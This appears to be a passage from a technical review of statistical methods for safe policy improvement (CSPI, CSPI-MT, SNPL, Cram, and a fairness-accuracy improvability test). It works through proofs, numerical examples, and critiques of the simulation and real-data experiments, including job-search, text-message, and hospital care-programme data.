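Joint coverage means that G has probability at least 1 − γ in the limit. When G occurs, every cutoff that passes has 0 < Lᵢ ≤ τᵢ and is therefore better than the baseline, so the algorithm can choose any of them without error. If none passes, it keeps the baseline, which is not an error. An error is therefore possible only when G fails, which has probability at most γ in the limit. The search uses separate records, and a finite list of candidates has only finitely many possible sets of tested cutoffs, so the same bound holds after averaging over the search results.

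This argument bounds the chance that the gain is negative, but it doesn't correct the estimate of the gain's size. The highest of several estimates still tends to be too high, so a manager who wants to report a gain should use the chosen cutoff's joint lower bound from the test data.

In Proposition 2, Cho and colleagues claim "asymptotically correct joint coverage", but their formula only limits the probability that Lᵢ exceeds τᵢ to γ for each cutoff i separately. With several cutoffs, the chance that at least one bound is too high could then exceed γ. The proof above needs "for all i" inside the probability, which is where Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller put it in their definition. The sup-t multiplier does provide this stronger property because it comes from the largest error in each simulated vector, so the mistake is in the statement of the proposition and not in the method.

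Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller prove joint coverage only for a fixed distribution, so their result by itself establishes only pointwise safety for CSPI-MT. Uniform safety also requires that, uniformly over the distribution class, the estimates are jointly close to normal and the estimated covariances are accurate. These conditions are enough when the number of cutoffs is fixed, because the possible correlation matrices then form a closed and bounded set on which the multiplier is continuous. Small errors in the estimated correlations therefore cause only small errors in the multiplier, whatever the true correlations are.

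### Proposing cutoffs

CSPI scores each cutoff by its estimated chance of passing multiplied by its estimated gain. The estimated chance of passing is

Φ( τ̂/SE − z )

where τ̂ comes from the search data and SE is the standard error expected in the larger test set.

Suppose the outcome is weekly hours of work and the baseline treats nobody. Cutoff 60 would affect few people, and cutoff 45 many more:

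| Cutoff | Estimated gain (hours) | Expected standard error in the test | Chance of passing | CSPI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 64% | 0.32 |

CSPI would test cutoff 45. HCPI's search also predicts the test result, but only as pass or fail. If the estimated gain from cutoff 45 were 0.42 hours, its predicted bound would be just above zero, and HCPI would choose it over cutoff 60. At 0.41 hours, the bound would be just below zero, and HCPI would choose cutoff 60 instead. The same change would lower the CSPI score for cutoff 45 only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20.

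The 64% is probably optimistic because the formula assumes that the true gain equals the estimated 0.50 hours. That estimate comes from search data only a quarter the size of the test data, so its standard error is 0.50 hours, twice that of the test estimate. The search is also likely to have overestimated the gain of the cutoff with the highest score.

CSPI-MT relies less on any one estimate. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, here 60. It then checks every other cutoff with an estimated gain at least as high, beginning with those whose estimates are most correlated with the first cutoff's, because these raise the joint multiplier least. It adds a cutoff only if every cutoff in the enlarged set has a predicted lower bound above zero.

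In the example, the two estimates have a correlation of about 0.48 and the joint multiplier is 1.92. The predicted bounds are 0.07 for cutoff 60 and 0.02 for cutoff 45, so CSPI-MT tests both. If the estimated gains are exactly right, at least one cutoff passes under CSPI-MT 80% of the time, compared with 64% under CSPI. If cutoff 45 in fact has no effect, CSPI changes the policy only 5% of the time, while CSPI-MT still finds cutoff 60 at least 72% of the time.

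The procedure is a heuristic whose running time grows linearly with the number of candidates, but it may not find the best set to test. Checking every possible set would take exponential time because each set has its own multiplier.

### Three synthetic designs

Cho and colleagues compared their methods with two versions of HCPI, which they modified to test the policy difference instead of a fixed baseline value. In the synthetic data, the score S was spread evenly between −2 and 2, and half of the people received the treatment at random.

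| Design | Average effect at score S | Baseline | Best available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Treat nobody | 0.50, at cutoff 0 |
| 2 | −2 up to −1.5, then 0, then 4 from 1.5 | Treat everybody | 0.25, at any cutoff from −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 at every score | Treat nobody | None |

The experiments used 500 simulations at each value of γ, with ten values between 1% and 20% in designs 1 and 2 and twenty values in design 3. At γ = 5% in designs 1 and 2, CSPI and CSPI-MT passed the safety test more than twice as often as the t-test version of HCPI. At the smallest γ, their expected improvement was at least four times as large.

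Much of this advantage probably comes from how the data were simulated. Two characteristics other than the score explain about 93% of the outcome's variance in each treatment group, and the regression model could learn their effects almost perfectly. In design 1, cutoff 0 would need about 2,700 test records to pass half the time with the doubly robust estimate, and 7,600 with inverse-propensity weighting. Few social programmes have outcomes this predictable, so a doubling of the pass rate is a favourable case.

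Cho and colleagues describe linear regression as the correct model for these designs. In design 2, that is true only if the regression includes the two jumps in the effect, since a straight line in S cannot reproduce them. Leaving the jumps out hardly affects precision, because they are tiny compared with the other variation in outcomes.

CSPI-MT had its largest advantage in design 2. The treatment has no average effect on people with scores between −1.5 and 1.5, so every cutoff in that range has the same true gain. But cutoff 1.5 changes the treatment of seven times as many people as cutoff −1.5, and the standard error of its estimated gain is about 2.6 times as large. A cutoff with a noisy estimate can easily have the highest estimated gain in the search data and then fail the test. CSPI-MT begins with the cutoff most likely to pass, which favours cutoffs near −1.5, where the estimates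 are less noisy.

CSPI differs from HCPI in both its estimator and its search, so the experiments cannot show how much HCPI would gain from the doubly robust estimate alone.

### The French job-search data

The real data came from a randomised experiment with 33,797 unemployed people in France. The outcome was whether a person had found work within six months, and the score was age. The treatment was counselling from the public employment service, and the control group received counselling from private firms. The baseline "treat nobody" therefore means sending everyone to a private firm.

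Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand ran the experiment and compared both programmes with the standard, less intensive service (*Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job-Seekers*, 2012). In the published version (Behaghel et al., 2014), they found no statistically significant difference between the effects of offering the public and private programmes. More people enrolled in the private programme, so the effect per participant was twice as large in the public one. A policy that assigns people by age can control only which programme they are offered, and the small difference between the effects of the two offers makes improvements hard to detect.

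Cho and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 25,000 people with replacement from the file and used boosted decision trees to predict outcomes. At γ = 5%, CSPI and CSPI-MT passed the test about 50% more often than HCPI's t-test.

Some of this difference may come from how the t-test calculates its standard error. Both methods estimate the propensity as the share of people treated, which makes the inverse-propensity estimate more precise, but the t-test's formula does not account for the added precision. In the example with job rates of 35% and 30%, and a candidate that changes everyone's treatment, the t-test's standard error is 22% too large. If the true gain were one actual standard error, correcting the formula would raise the pass rate from 16% to 26%. A t-test with a corrected standard error might therefore match much of CSPI's performance on these data without an outcome model.

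The pass rates also do not show how often the adopted cutoffs were improvements, since nobody knows the true policy differences for real people. Cho and colleagues used estimates from a resample the size of the full file as the true values. If they drew only one such resample, the error in those estimates would be about three-quarters as large as the error in the test, which used 20,000 records. Even exact values would describe only the people in the file, not the French unemployed population they came from. The experiment is good evidence that CSPI finds more apparent improvements on realistic data, but weak evidence about its error rate.

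### The case for an asymptotic guarantee

Cho and colleagues chose an asymptotic guarantee for practical reasons. Finite-sample bounds are conservative, so they lead to fewer improvements. Bootstrap bounds have accurate error rates but are slow to compute when there are many policies. A normal approximation needs only an estimate and its standard error for one cutoff, and several cutoffs also require a quick simulation.

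In design 1 with 10,000 test records, the estimated gain from cutoff 0, whose true gain is 0.50, would have to exceed these values to pass at γ = 5%:

| Test | Required estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Finite-sample (Hoeffding) | 1.62 |
| t-test with inverse-propensity weighting | 0.44 |
| CSPI | 0.26 |

The finite-sample test would almost never pass, while CSPI would pass more than 90% of the time.

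This comparison overstates how much finite-sample guarantees generally reduce the detection rate, because Cho and colleagues replaced HCPI's original concentration inequality, which uses the estimated standard deviation, with Hoeffding's inequality. On the French data, Hoeffding's inequality requires an estimated gain of almost ten percentage points. If the standard deviation of the inverse-propensity terms were 1.5, an inequality like HCPI's would require about three points, and a t-test about 1.7. A finite-sample guarantee would still reduce the detection rate, but might not reduce it to zero.

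### Error rates when no cutoff is better

In design 3, a simulation with 2,000 records, the policy with the highest estimated gain was usually worse than the baseline. The safety tests prevented most of the errors that would have come from choosing a worse policy, and the error rates of CSPI, CSPI-MT and both versions of HCPI stayed below γ.

Design 3 is a demanding test of the search but not the hardest test of the safety check. Treating everybody lowers the average outcome by 0.25, or about 0.45 standard errors with 1,600 test records. At γ = 5%, that policy would pass CSPI's test 1.8% of the time. A cutoff that treats only 5% of people has an effect about 0.1 standard errors below zero and would pass 4% of the time. The error rate in this design is therefore below γ partly because of the size of the harm, and an effect of −0.01 would have been a stricter test.

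All the experiments also used randomised treatment with the same propensity for everyone. They did not test the double robustness that CSPI would need with observational data, where both models could be wrong. They also did not include rare, extreme outcomes or cutoffs that affect only a few people. The simulations therefore support CSPI's error rates only for randomised data similar to design 3.

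## Many outcomes and thousands of candidates: SNPL

CSPI and CSPI-MT evaluate a policy on one outcome, but organisations often care about several. Text messages can bring users back to an app, for example, but each message costs money. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) present a method for such cases called safe noisy policy learning. It searches for the policy with the highest value on a goal outcome, subject to limits on how much certain "guardrail" outcomes can worsen. They designed it for thousands of candidate policies whose effects are small compared with the noise in the data.

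### Safety with tolerances

Each guardrail outcome j has a weight w_j between −1 and 0. A weight of −0.05 allows a fall of up to 5% from the baseline's value, and a weight of 0 allows none. If V_j(π) is the value of policy π on outcome j, its margin on that outcome is

m_j(π) = V_j(π) − (1 + w_j) · V_j(π₀)

An algorithm is safe if, at every sample size,

Pr_P[ m_j(π̂) < 0 for at least one guardrail j ] ≤ γ

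The goal can also be a guardrail. If it is the only guardrail and has weight 0, the safety condition is the ordinary definition of finite-sample safety.

Suppose the job-search service wants more clients in work and will accept a 5% fall in the share satisfied with it. The weights are 0 for jobs and −0.05 for satisfaction. Satisfaction is 80% under the baseline, so it must stay at or above 76%.

| Policy | In work | Satisfied | Margin on jobs | Margin on satisfaction |
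|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 80% | 0 | 4 points |
| Counsel at 55+ | 33% | 77% | 3 points | 1 point |
| Counsel at 45+ | 35% | 74% | 5 points | −2 points |

Choosing cutoff 45 is an error, although it puts the most people in work. Keeping the baseline is never an error because its margins cannot be negative.

SNPL computes a lower confidence bound on every margin, and a policy passes only if all its bounds are above zero. Cho and colleagues correct for every combination of policy and guardrail, so with ten policies and two guardrails they correct for twenty bounds. Correcting for ten would be enough for safety, because an unsafe policy has at least one negative margin and can pass only if the bound on that margin is too high. With γ = 10% and a normal approximation, this would lower the multiplier on the standard error from 2.58 to 2.33, which tightens the bounds as much as having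 about 23% more records. The full correction is useful only to a manager who wants to report bounds on both outcomes at once.

Cho and colleagues describe earlier work on safe policy learning as limited to a single outcome, but *Multi-Objective SPIBB* had already sought reinforcement learning policies that perform at least as well as the baseline on each of several objectives.

### A limit for one distribution at a time

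SNPL has two versions. The finite-sample version uses inverse-propensity weighting and a concentration inequality. Its constants do not depend on the data distribution, so the guarantee covers every distribution with outcomes between 0 and 1 and known propensities above a fixed constant.

The asymptotic version uses doubly robust estimates and the sup-t multiplier from CSPI-MT. Its definition of safety is

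lim sup (n → ∞) Pr_P[ m_j(π̂) < 0 for at least one guardrail j ] ≤ γ

P is the single distribution that generated the data, and the formula has no supremum over distributions, so the guarantee is pointwise, unlike the one in Definition 3 of the CSPI-MT paper. The greedy rule, extended to several outcomes, considers all the policies whose estimated margins are positive and returns the one with the highest estimated goal value. This rule also satisfies the guarantee, so SNPL would not need confidence bounds or noise to meet this definition.

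SNPL's assumptions provide much of what a uniform guarantee requires. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and propensities have a lower bound, so any one record can contribute only a limited amount to an estimate. These bounds rule out the rare, enormous losses that CSPI's stated class allows. Because the propensities are known, the outcome model's error only has to shrink at a common rate across all distributions, and an analyst could remove even that condition by using inverse-propensity weighting.

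The remaining assumption is that the variance of outcomes among people with the same characteristics and treatment is bounded away from zero. A uniform version would need a single positive lower bound for the whole class. For a guardrail with weight 0, each candidate would also have to affect a minimum share of people, as with CSPI, because people whom both policies treat alike contribute nothing to the margin. A guardrail with weight −0.5 does not need this condition, because half of each unaffected person's outcome remains in the margin and keeps its variance above zero.

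### Choosing and testing on the same records

With 2,949 candidates and two guardrails, a Bonferroni correction for 5,898 bounds raises the multiplier to about 4.15 at γ = 10%. Data splitting avoids the correction but leaves fewer records for each step. SNPL uses every record twice, first to choose a short list and then to test it. This is safe only if the short list depends very little on any one record.

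A randomised algorithm A is ε-stable if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[ A(D) ∈ E ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(D′) ∈ E ]

The probabilities here come only from the algorithm's own random choices. Computer scientists call this condition differential privacy, which protects individuals by hiding whether their record is in a dataset. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) and other work have shown that differential privacy also limits overfitting.

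Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove the bound that SNPL needs. Suppose that, for any short list fixed in advance, the confidence bounds fail with probability at most γ′. If an ε-stable algorithm instead picks the list from the same n independent records, the bounds fail with probability at most

γ′ · exp( nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2) ) + δ

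for any δ above zero. Setting this equal to γ and solving for γ′ gives the corrected error level:

γ′(δ) = (γ − δ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/δ)/2) )

Cho and colleagues set ε = 0.1/√n, which makes n cancel. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the two terms in the exponent are 0.005 and 0.163, so

γ′ = 0.09 × e^(−0.168) ≈ 0.076

The analyst can choose δ to maximize γ′. Here the best δ is about 0.0013, which gives γ′ ≈ 0.081. The inequality holds for every distribution and every sample size, so in the asymptotic version only the confidence bounds depend on a limit.

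### How Laplace noise makes the screening stable

A rule that keeps every candidate with positive bounds is not stable, because changing one record can move a bound from just below zero to just above it. SNPL adds noise to the comparison. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e over each distance b, called the scale. If changing one record moves a score by at most B, the probability density of the noisy score changes by a factor of at most e^(B/b), so a larger scale makes the result more stable.

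The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a random threshold from a Laplace distribution with scale 2Bη/ε, where η is the maximum length of the short list.
2. Go through the candidates in turn. Take the lowest of each candidate's bounds, add Laplace noise with scale 4Bη/ε, and keep the candidate if the result exceeds the threshold. Stop once the list has η candidates.
3. Recalculate the bounds for the short list at error level γ′, without noise. Among the candidates whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal value. If there are none, keep the baseline.

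This screening method is the sparse vector technique from differential privacy. The noise it needs grows with the number of candidates kept but not with the number examined, so a list of thousands needs no more noise than a list of thirty. (The published pseudocode has γ where step 3 needs γ′, and its sup-t formula repeats the sign error in CSPI-MT.)

The asymptotic version has a gap in its stability proof. Its doubly robust scores depend on outcome models fitted to the same data, so changing one record can alter the predictions for many others. The formula for B does not account for the modelling method, so it cannot cover a model that reacts strongly to single records. Training the models on separate data would close the gap.

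### What the correction and the noise cost

For ten policies and two guardrails, correcting the error level from 10% to 8.1% raises the Bonferroni multiplier from 2.58 to 2.65, which requires only about 6% more records. The sup-t multiplier is even lower when the candidates resemble one another.

The noise is a much larger cost. In their main experiment, Cho and colleagues used a propensity of 1/2, η = 10 and ε = 0.1/√n. With 12,000 records, the finite-sample formula gives B ≈ 0.0029 and ε ≈ 0.00091, so the scale of the threshold noise is

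2 × 0.0029 × 10 / 0.00091 ≈ 63

The noise added to each candidate has twice that scale, about 125, while the margins must lie between −1 and 1. A candidate whose lowest bound is 0.1 is therefore less than 0.1 percentage points more likely to reach the short list than one whose lowest bound is −0.1.

This much noise makes screening almost random. The algorithm keeps about half the candidates it examines, so it usually fills its list after examining 15 to 30 of the 2,949, and the ones it tests depend mainly on the order of the candidates. Cho and colleagues note that the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and infer that, with large datasets, screening will mostly keep policies that meet the requirements. But by their formula, the threshold noise reaches a scale of 0.01 only at about 470 billion records. The asymptotic formula gives roughly twice as much noise at the same sample size.

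Adding less noise makes screening less stable, which requires a larger correction. At ε = 0.5/√n, the top of the range Cho and colleagues recommend, γ′ falls to about 3.5%, and with 12,000 records the threshold noise still has a scale of about 14.

*Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2020) analyses the same trade-off for choosing the largest of many normally distributed estimates. With 2,949 estimates and a 10% error rate, one setting of its method lowers the multiplier from 4.15 to 2.36 and adds noise with a scale of 8.6 standard errors. This noise is enough to hide most differences between candidates, but SNPL's threshold noise is much larger, at least 3,400 standard errors. This is partly because SNPL guards against the worst possible change to any dataset, while Zrnic and Jordan's definition of stability takes account of how the data are distributed.

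### The text-message experiment

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a randomised trial from a large consumer technology company. The trial compared two treatments and measured user retention and the cost of sending text messages. Of its roughly 1.2 million records, most were used to build the 2,949 candidate policies, leaving about 13,000 for choosing and testing. The candidates roughly form a Pareto frontier, a set of policies in which a gain on one outcome requires a loss on the other.

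The baseline gave everyone the same treatment. A new policy had to keep retention at least as high and could raise costs by up to 50%. Cho and colleagues ran 300 simulations with γ = 10%, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the 13,000 records.

The paper compares SNPL with a Bonferroni correction over all the candidates and with three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the records to choose one policy and the rest to test it. SNPL had the highest detection rate at every sample size. The approximate figures below are calculated from the differences and percentage increases in the paper.

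| Version | Records | SNPL's detection rate | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-sample | 8,000 | about 80% | about 20% |
| Finite-sample | 12,000 | 99.3% | 34% |
| Asymptotic | 1,000 | about 90% | about 60% |

At 12,000 records, SNPL's expected improvement in retention was 2.5 times that of the best alternative. Its detection rate was 2.9 times as high, which suggests that its changes improved retention slightly less on average than the alternative's did. In the asymptotic comparison at 4,000 records, Bonferroni had a larger expected improvement than SNPL because it could choose among all 2,949 policies.

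An almost random short list can succeed this often only if a large share of the candidates are safe by a wide margin. At 12,000 records, a policy passes the finite-sample test only if both estimated margins exceed 3.4 standard errors, and SNPL found such a policy in nearly every simulation. Cho and colleagues describe the data as having very low signal-to-noise ratios, as small as 0.008, but that is the lowest ratio among thousands of candidates and is weak evidence about the typical one.

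SNPL's advantage over data splitting probably comes from testing up to ten policies instead of one. The split that tests on 75% of the data has tighter bounds than SNPL, but it can find an improvement only if the one policy it chose from the other 25% passes the test. Cho and colleagues did not include a split that tests several policies, as CSPI-MT does. They also did not try choosing ten candidates before looking at the 13,000 records, perhaps with the data used to build the policies. That approach would need no noise or stability correction, and could well match SNPL's detection rate.

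SNPL did much worse on synthetic data with larger effects and 1,000 records:

| Candidates | Detection: SNPL | Detection: Bonferroni | Detection: 25% split | Gain: SNPL | Gain: Bonferroni | Gain: 25% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 63% | 47% | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 54% | 51% | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| 2,500 | 20% | 54% | 51% | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.051 |

Cho and colleagues attribute this to SNPL being designed for weak signals and large sets of candidates. The makeup of the candidates is another likely reason. In this setup, only about a third of them are truly as good as the baseline on the goal, so ten arbitrary ones are less likely to include a policy with a large enough gain to pass.

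### Zero errors in 300 simulations

SNPL and Bonferroni made no errors in any of the experiments. With no errors in 300 simulations, the true error rate at a given setting is probably below 1%, well under the tolerated 10%. This could be because the bounds are wider than necessary or because few of the tested candidates were close to the limits. The extra correction for guardrails certainly makes the bounds wider than necessary, but the experiment cannot show which explanation accounts for the low error rate because it has no setting in which every candidate falls just short of a requirement.

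The data splits did make errors in small samples. With 500 records or fewer, the split that used 75% of the data to choose a policy had an error rate as high as 44%. Cho and colleagues calculated this rate as a share of the changes the method made, whereas γ limits errors as a share of all samples. If the method changed the policy in fewer than 23% of samples, its overall error rate was still below 10%.

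Resampling further limits what the error rates can show. As with the French job-search data, the "true" policy values were estimates, here from the entire dataset, including the records that Cho and colleagues resampled. A candidate that looks good in the 13,000 records only by luck will tend to look good in every resample and also in the "true" values, so the experiment counts a switch to it as correct. Sampling error also spreads the candidates' estimated values further apart than their real values, which leaves fewer near-ties and makes safe choices look easier.

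### Reusing data by retraining: the Cram method

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, use all the data for both learning and testing without adding noise. Their method divides the records into batches, trains a policy on the first batch, retrains it on the first two, and so on. After each round, it uses the batches not yet seen to estimate how much the new policy differs in value from the previous one. The sum of these differences estimates the total gain of the final policy over the baseline:

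τ̂ = τ̂(π₁ vs π₀) + τ̂(π₂ vs π₁) + … + τ̂(π_{T−1} vs π_{T−2})

With 1,000 records in 20 batches, the method uses 950 records to test the first policy against the baseline and 50 to test the nineteenth against the eighteenth. Early rounds usually change the policy most, so the largest changes get the most test data. The final policy is trained on all 1,000 records, which leaves none to test the last update. The method requires the changes between rounds to shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the round number, so that the last change is negligible. If a learning algorithm is not stable enough, the analyst can mix each new policy with the previous one and give the new policy less weight in later rounds.

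Across 77 simulated settings, the standard error was more than 40% smaller than with a split that tested on 20% of the data. Jia and colleagues equate this to tripling the test set, to 60% of the records. A split that tests on 80%, as CSPI does, should be more precise, but leaves only 20% of the records for choosing a policy.

Cram produces a confidence interval, so a manager could choose to adopt the final policy only if a one-sided lower bound on its gain is above zero. Unlike SNPL, it needs no list of candidates, but Jia and colleagues developed it for a single outcome. They prove normality for a fixed distribution, which supports only pointwise safety. The proof also assumes that the learned policy does not converge to the baseline. They call this assumption trivial, but when the baseline is the best policy available, a good learning algorithm may well converge to it.

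## Testing whether a fairer and more accurate algorithm exists

Some legal disputes over discrimination depend on whether there is a policy better than the baseline on several outcomes. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deliberate, from disparate impact, in which a practice burdens a protected group disproportionately, whatever the intent. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) describes how a disparate-impact case over hiring proceeds. A job applicant first shows that the selection process has a disparate impact. The employer can answer that a business necessity justifies the process. The applicant must then show either that this justification is faulty or that another practice would meet the same need with less disparate impact. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative, and its existence can decide the case.

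*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach et al., 2024) proposes a statistical test for whether an algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative. Here the algorithms are the policies, and the one in use is the baseline.

Federal agencies have since narrowed disparate-impact liability. The Department of Justice (2025) rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI rules, which would have covered the hospital in Auerbach and colleagues' application. Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, Title VII. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that it covers AI hiring tools. But the lawyers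 de Kervor and Levine report a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate-impact claims are unconstitutional. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, maintain that federal agencies cannot rewrite these laws and that liability remains under state and federal statutes.

### What counts as an improvement

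Each record contains a person's characteristics X, an outcome Y and a group, r or b. An accuracy utility scores how well a decision suits the person's outcome, and a fairness utility measures whatever the groups should receive equally. For a policy a, write A_r(a) and A_b(a) for the average accuracy utility in each group, and F_r(a) and F_b(a) for the average fairness utility. A candidate a₁ improves on the baseline a₀ if all three of these hold:

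- A_r(a₁) > A_r(a₀)
- A_b(a₁) > A_b(a₀)
- |F_r(a₁) − F_b(a₁)| < |F_r(a₀) − F_b(a₀)|

Suppose a hospital enrols patients in a programme of extra care. Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the decision is right, and the fairness utility is 1 for an enrolled patient and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Accuracy, r | Accuracy, b | Enrolled, r | Enrolled, b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 86% | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
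| Candidate 1 | 82% | 87% | 15% | 19% | 4 points |
| Candidate 2 | 85% | 85% | 18% | 19% | 1 point |

Candidate 1 is an improvement. Candidate 2 has the smallest gap and, if the groups are equally large, the highest overall accuracy, but it is less accurate than the baseline for group b.

The null hypothesis is that no policy in a permitted class improves on the baseline. The class can reflect outside constraints, such as a fixed number of places in the programme. The error to avoid is declaring that an improvement exists when the candidate that passed the test does not improve on the baseline.

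The test needs no propensities because it assumes that the decision does not change a person's Y, so we can use every record to evaluate every candidate. The assumption is reasonable when Y is, say, a diagnosis made before enrolment, but less so when Y is the patient's health a year later, which the programme may have improved.

### The median of several splits

The procedure repeats ordinary data splitting:

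1. Divide the records at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a candidate on the training part, by any method.
3. On the test part, calculate a p-value for each of the three conditions and keep the largest. (A p-value is the probability of evidence at least this favourable if the condition only just failed.)
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new random divisions until there are K p-values.
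5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median of the K p-values is below γ/2.

Because the test uses the largest p-value, a candidate passes only if the evidence for each condition is strong enough. The test needs no correction for the number of conditions, for the same reason that SNPL needed none for its guardrails. Requiring all three conditions makes real improvements harder to detect. If each condition is true and passes 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three pass only 51% of the time.

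The accuracy conditions are also stricter than the legal standard. An alternative exactly as accurate as the baseline could meet an employer's needs, but it would rarely pass because the test requires evidence of higher accuracy in both groups. A regulator could bring the test closer to the law by allowing a small loss of accuracy, as SNPL does with its guardrails.

With one split, the test result depends partly on how the records happened to be divided. Auerbach and colleagues call this a "p-value lottery" and analyse it as a game between a policymaker and an analyst who may manipulate the result. If 30% of all possible divisions of a dataset give a p-value below the threshold, an analyst who tries ten random divisions and reports the lowest p-value has a 97% chance of a rejection. If each attempt must use the median p-value from seven divisions, that chance falls to 74%. With 51 divisions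 per attempt it is about 1%, because the median then hardly changes from one attempt to the next. Using more splits does not prevent an analyst from trying several training methods or definitions of accuracy and reporting the most favourable result.

### Why the threshold is γ/2

The K p-values come from overlapping records, so they depend on one another in a way that is hard to describe. Auerbach and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which holds for any dependence. If the null hypothesis is true, each p-value is below a threshold t with probability at most t (in the limit), so the average share of p-values below t is also at most t. For the median to be below t, at least half of them must be. A share that averages at most t can reach one half with probability at most 2t:

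Pr[ median < t ] ≤ 2t

Setting t = γ/2 gives an error rate of at most γ.

An example with three splits shows that a threshold of γ can fail. Suppose that in 7.5% of samples exactly two of the three p-values are below 5%, with each pair equally likely, and that in all other samples none is. Each p-value is then below 5% in two-thirds of those samples, or 5% of all samples, as it should be. But the median is below 5% in 7.5% of samples. With seven splits the worst case is 8.75%, and with many splits it approaches 10%.

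Real p-values from repeated splits are unlikely to depend on one another in this way. If all seven were identical, their median would be below 2.5% in at most 2.5% of samples. If they were independent, this would happen in about 1 sample in 78,000. The halved threshold is therefore cautious. It raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 1.96, so a given gain needs about 42% more test records to pass the test half the time.

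### Candidates that change with the sample size

The usual central limit theorem applies to a candidate that stays fixed as the number of test records grows. But a trained candidate changes as records are added, since the training method may use more characteristics or grow deeper decision trees, and the candidates need not converge to a single policy. A theorem about each fixed candidate therefore does not rule out that, at every sample size, training produces a candidate for which the normal approximation is still poor.

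Auerbach and colleagues therefore prove their result for arbitrary sequences of candidates, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, one for each sample size. Suppose that along every sequence of non-improvements the error rate is at most γ in the limit. Then the largest error rate over all non-improvements must also be at most γ in the limit:

lim sup (n → ∞) sup (a not an improvement) Pr_P[ a passes ] ≤ γ

If the largest error rate among the candidates were not at most γ in the limit, some candidate would have an error rate above γ by a fixed margin at infinitely many sample sizes. Picking that candidate at each of those sizes would give a sequence that violates the assumption. Because the training records are separate from the test records, we can treat the trained candidate as fixed when analyzing the test. The overall error rate is an average of the error rates of the candidates that training might produce,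 so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

Their main theorem, like SNPL's asymptotic guarantee, concerns a single distribution P, but it requires much more. With a finite list of candidates, the greedy rule meets a pointwise guarantee because each harmful candidate has a fixed shortfall that enough data will reveal. A large class of policies can include harmful candidates with ever smaller shortfalls under the same P. Even if every candidate changes 5% of decisions, one may lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, another by 0.01, and so on. At every sample size, some are so close to the baseline that the greedy rule adopts them almost half the time. The greedy rule would therefore fail a guarantee that covers every candidate, while a valid safety test would meet it.

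A further result in the paper's appendix adds the supremum over distributions and so gives a uniform guarantee in the sense of Definition 3.

### When the candidate is almost the baseline

The candidates in that example are close to the baseline in accuracy, but they decide differently for one person in twenty. A candidate is harder to test when it decides almost every case as the baseline does. If the two policies are identical, the estimated difference and its standard error are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. If the policies differ for only a few people, the ratio is defined, but its distribution is far from normal. This was true of the earlier candidate that changed the treatment of about ten clients regardless of sample size.

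Suppose that the candidate and the baseline make different decisions for only four people in the test data, and that each change is as likely to be wrong as right. The candidate is then no more accurate than the baseline. But all four changes are right 6.25% of the time, and the estimated gain is then 2 standard errors, which passes a threshold of 1.96. A candidate with no real gain should pass that threshold only 2.5% of the time.

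Auerbach and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption of uniform non-degeneracy, which requires the correlation between the candidate's and the baseline's utilities to stay below some fixed number less than one. If both utilities have variance s² and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

2s²(1 − ρ)

so a limit on ρ keeps the difference from becoming noiseless. For two policies that are each right 80% of the time, changing 5% of decisions gives a correlation of 0.84, and changing 0.1% gives 0.997. The word "uniform" means that one limit on the correlation must apply to all candidates at all sample sizes. Otherwise each candidate could satisfy its own limit while the sequence drifted towards the baseline.

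The assumption is most doubtful when the null hypothesis is true. If nothing improves on the baseline, a good training method may well return candidates that get closer and closer to it. The Cram method has the same difficulty. As a precaution, an analyst can check how many decisions a candidate changes before testing it, and set the p-value to 1 if it changes less than a chosen share of decisions in either group. This cannot create false rejections, and it misses only improvements that affect very few people.

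### A hospital's care programme

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had examined in 2019. A hospital used the algorithm to select patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally sick White patients, so the algorithm understated their need.

The data covered 48,784 patients, and the test used seven splits. When accuracy was measured by patients' health, the median p-value was 0.0001, below the threshold of 0.025. The test thus found that the hospital could have used a policy that was more accurate for both groups and had a smaller disparity between them.

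The researchers also tested for larger improvements to see how much the data could establish. The test still rejected the null hypothesis when they required the disparity to shrink by up to about 64%. For accuracy, the limit was about 9%. There was much more room to reduce the disparity than to select sicker patients.

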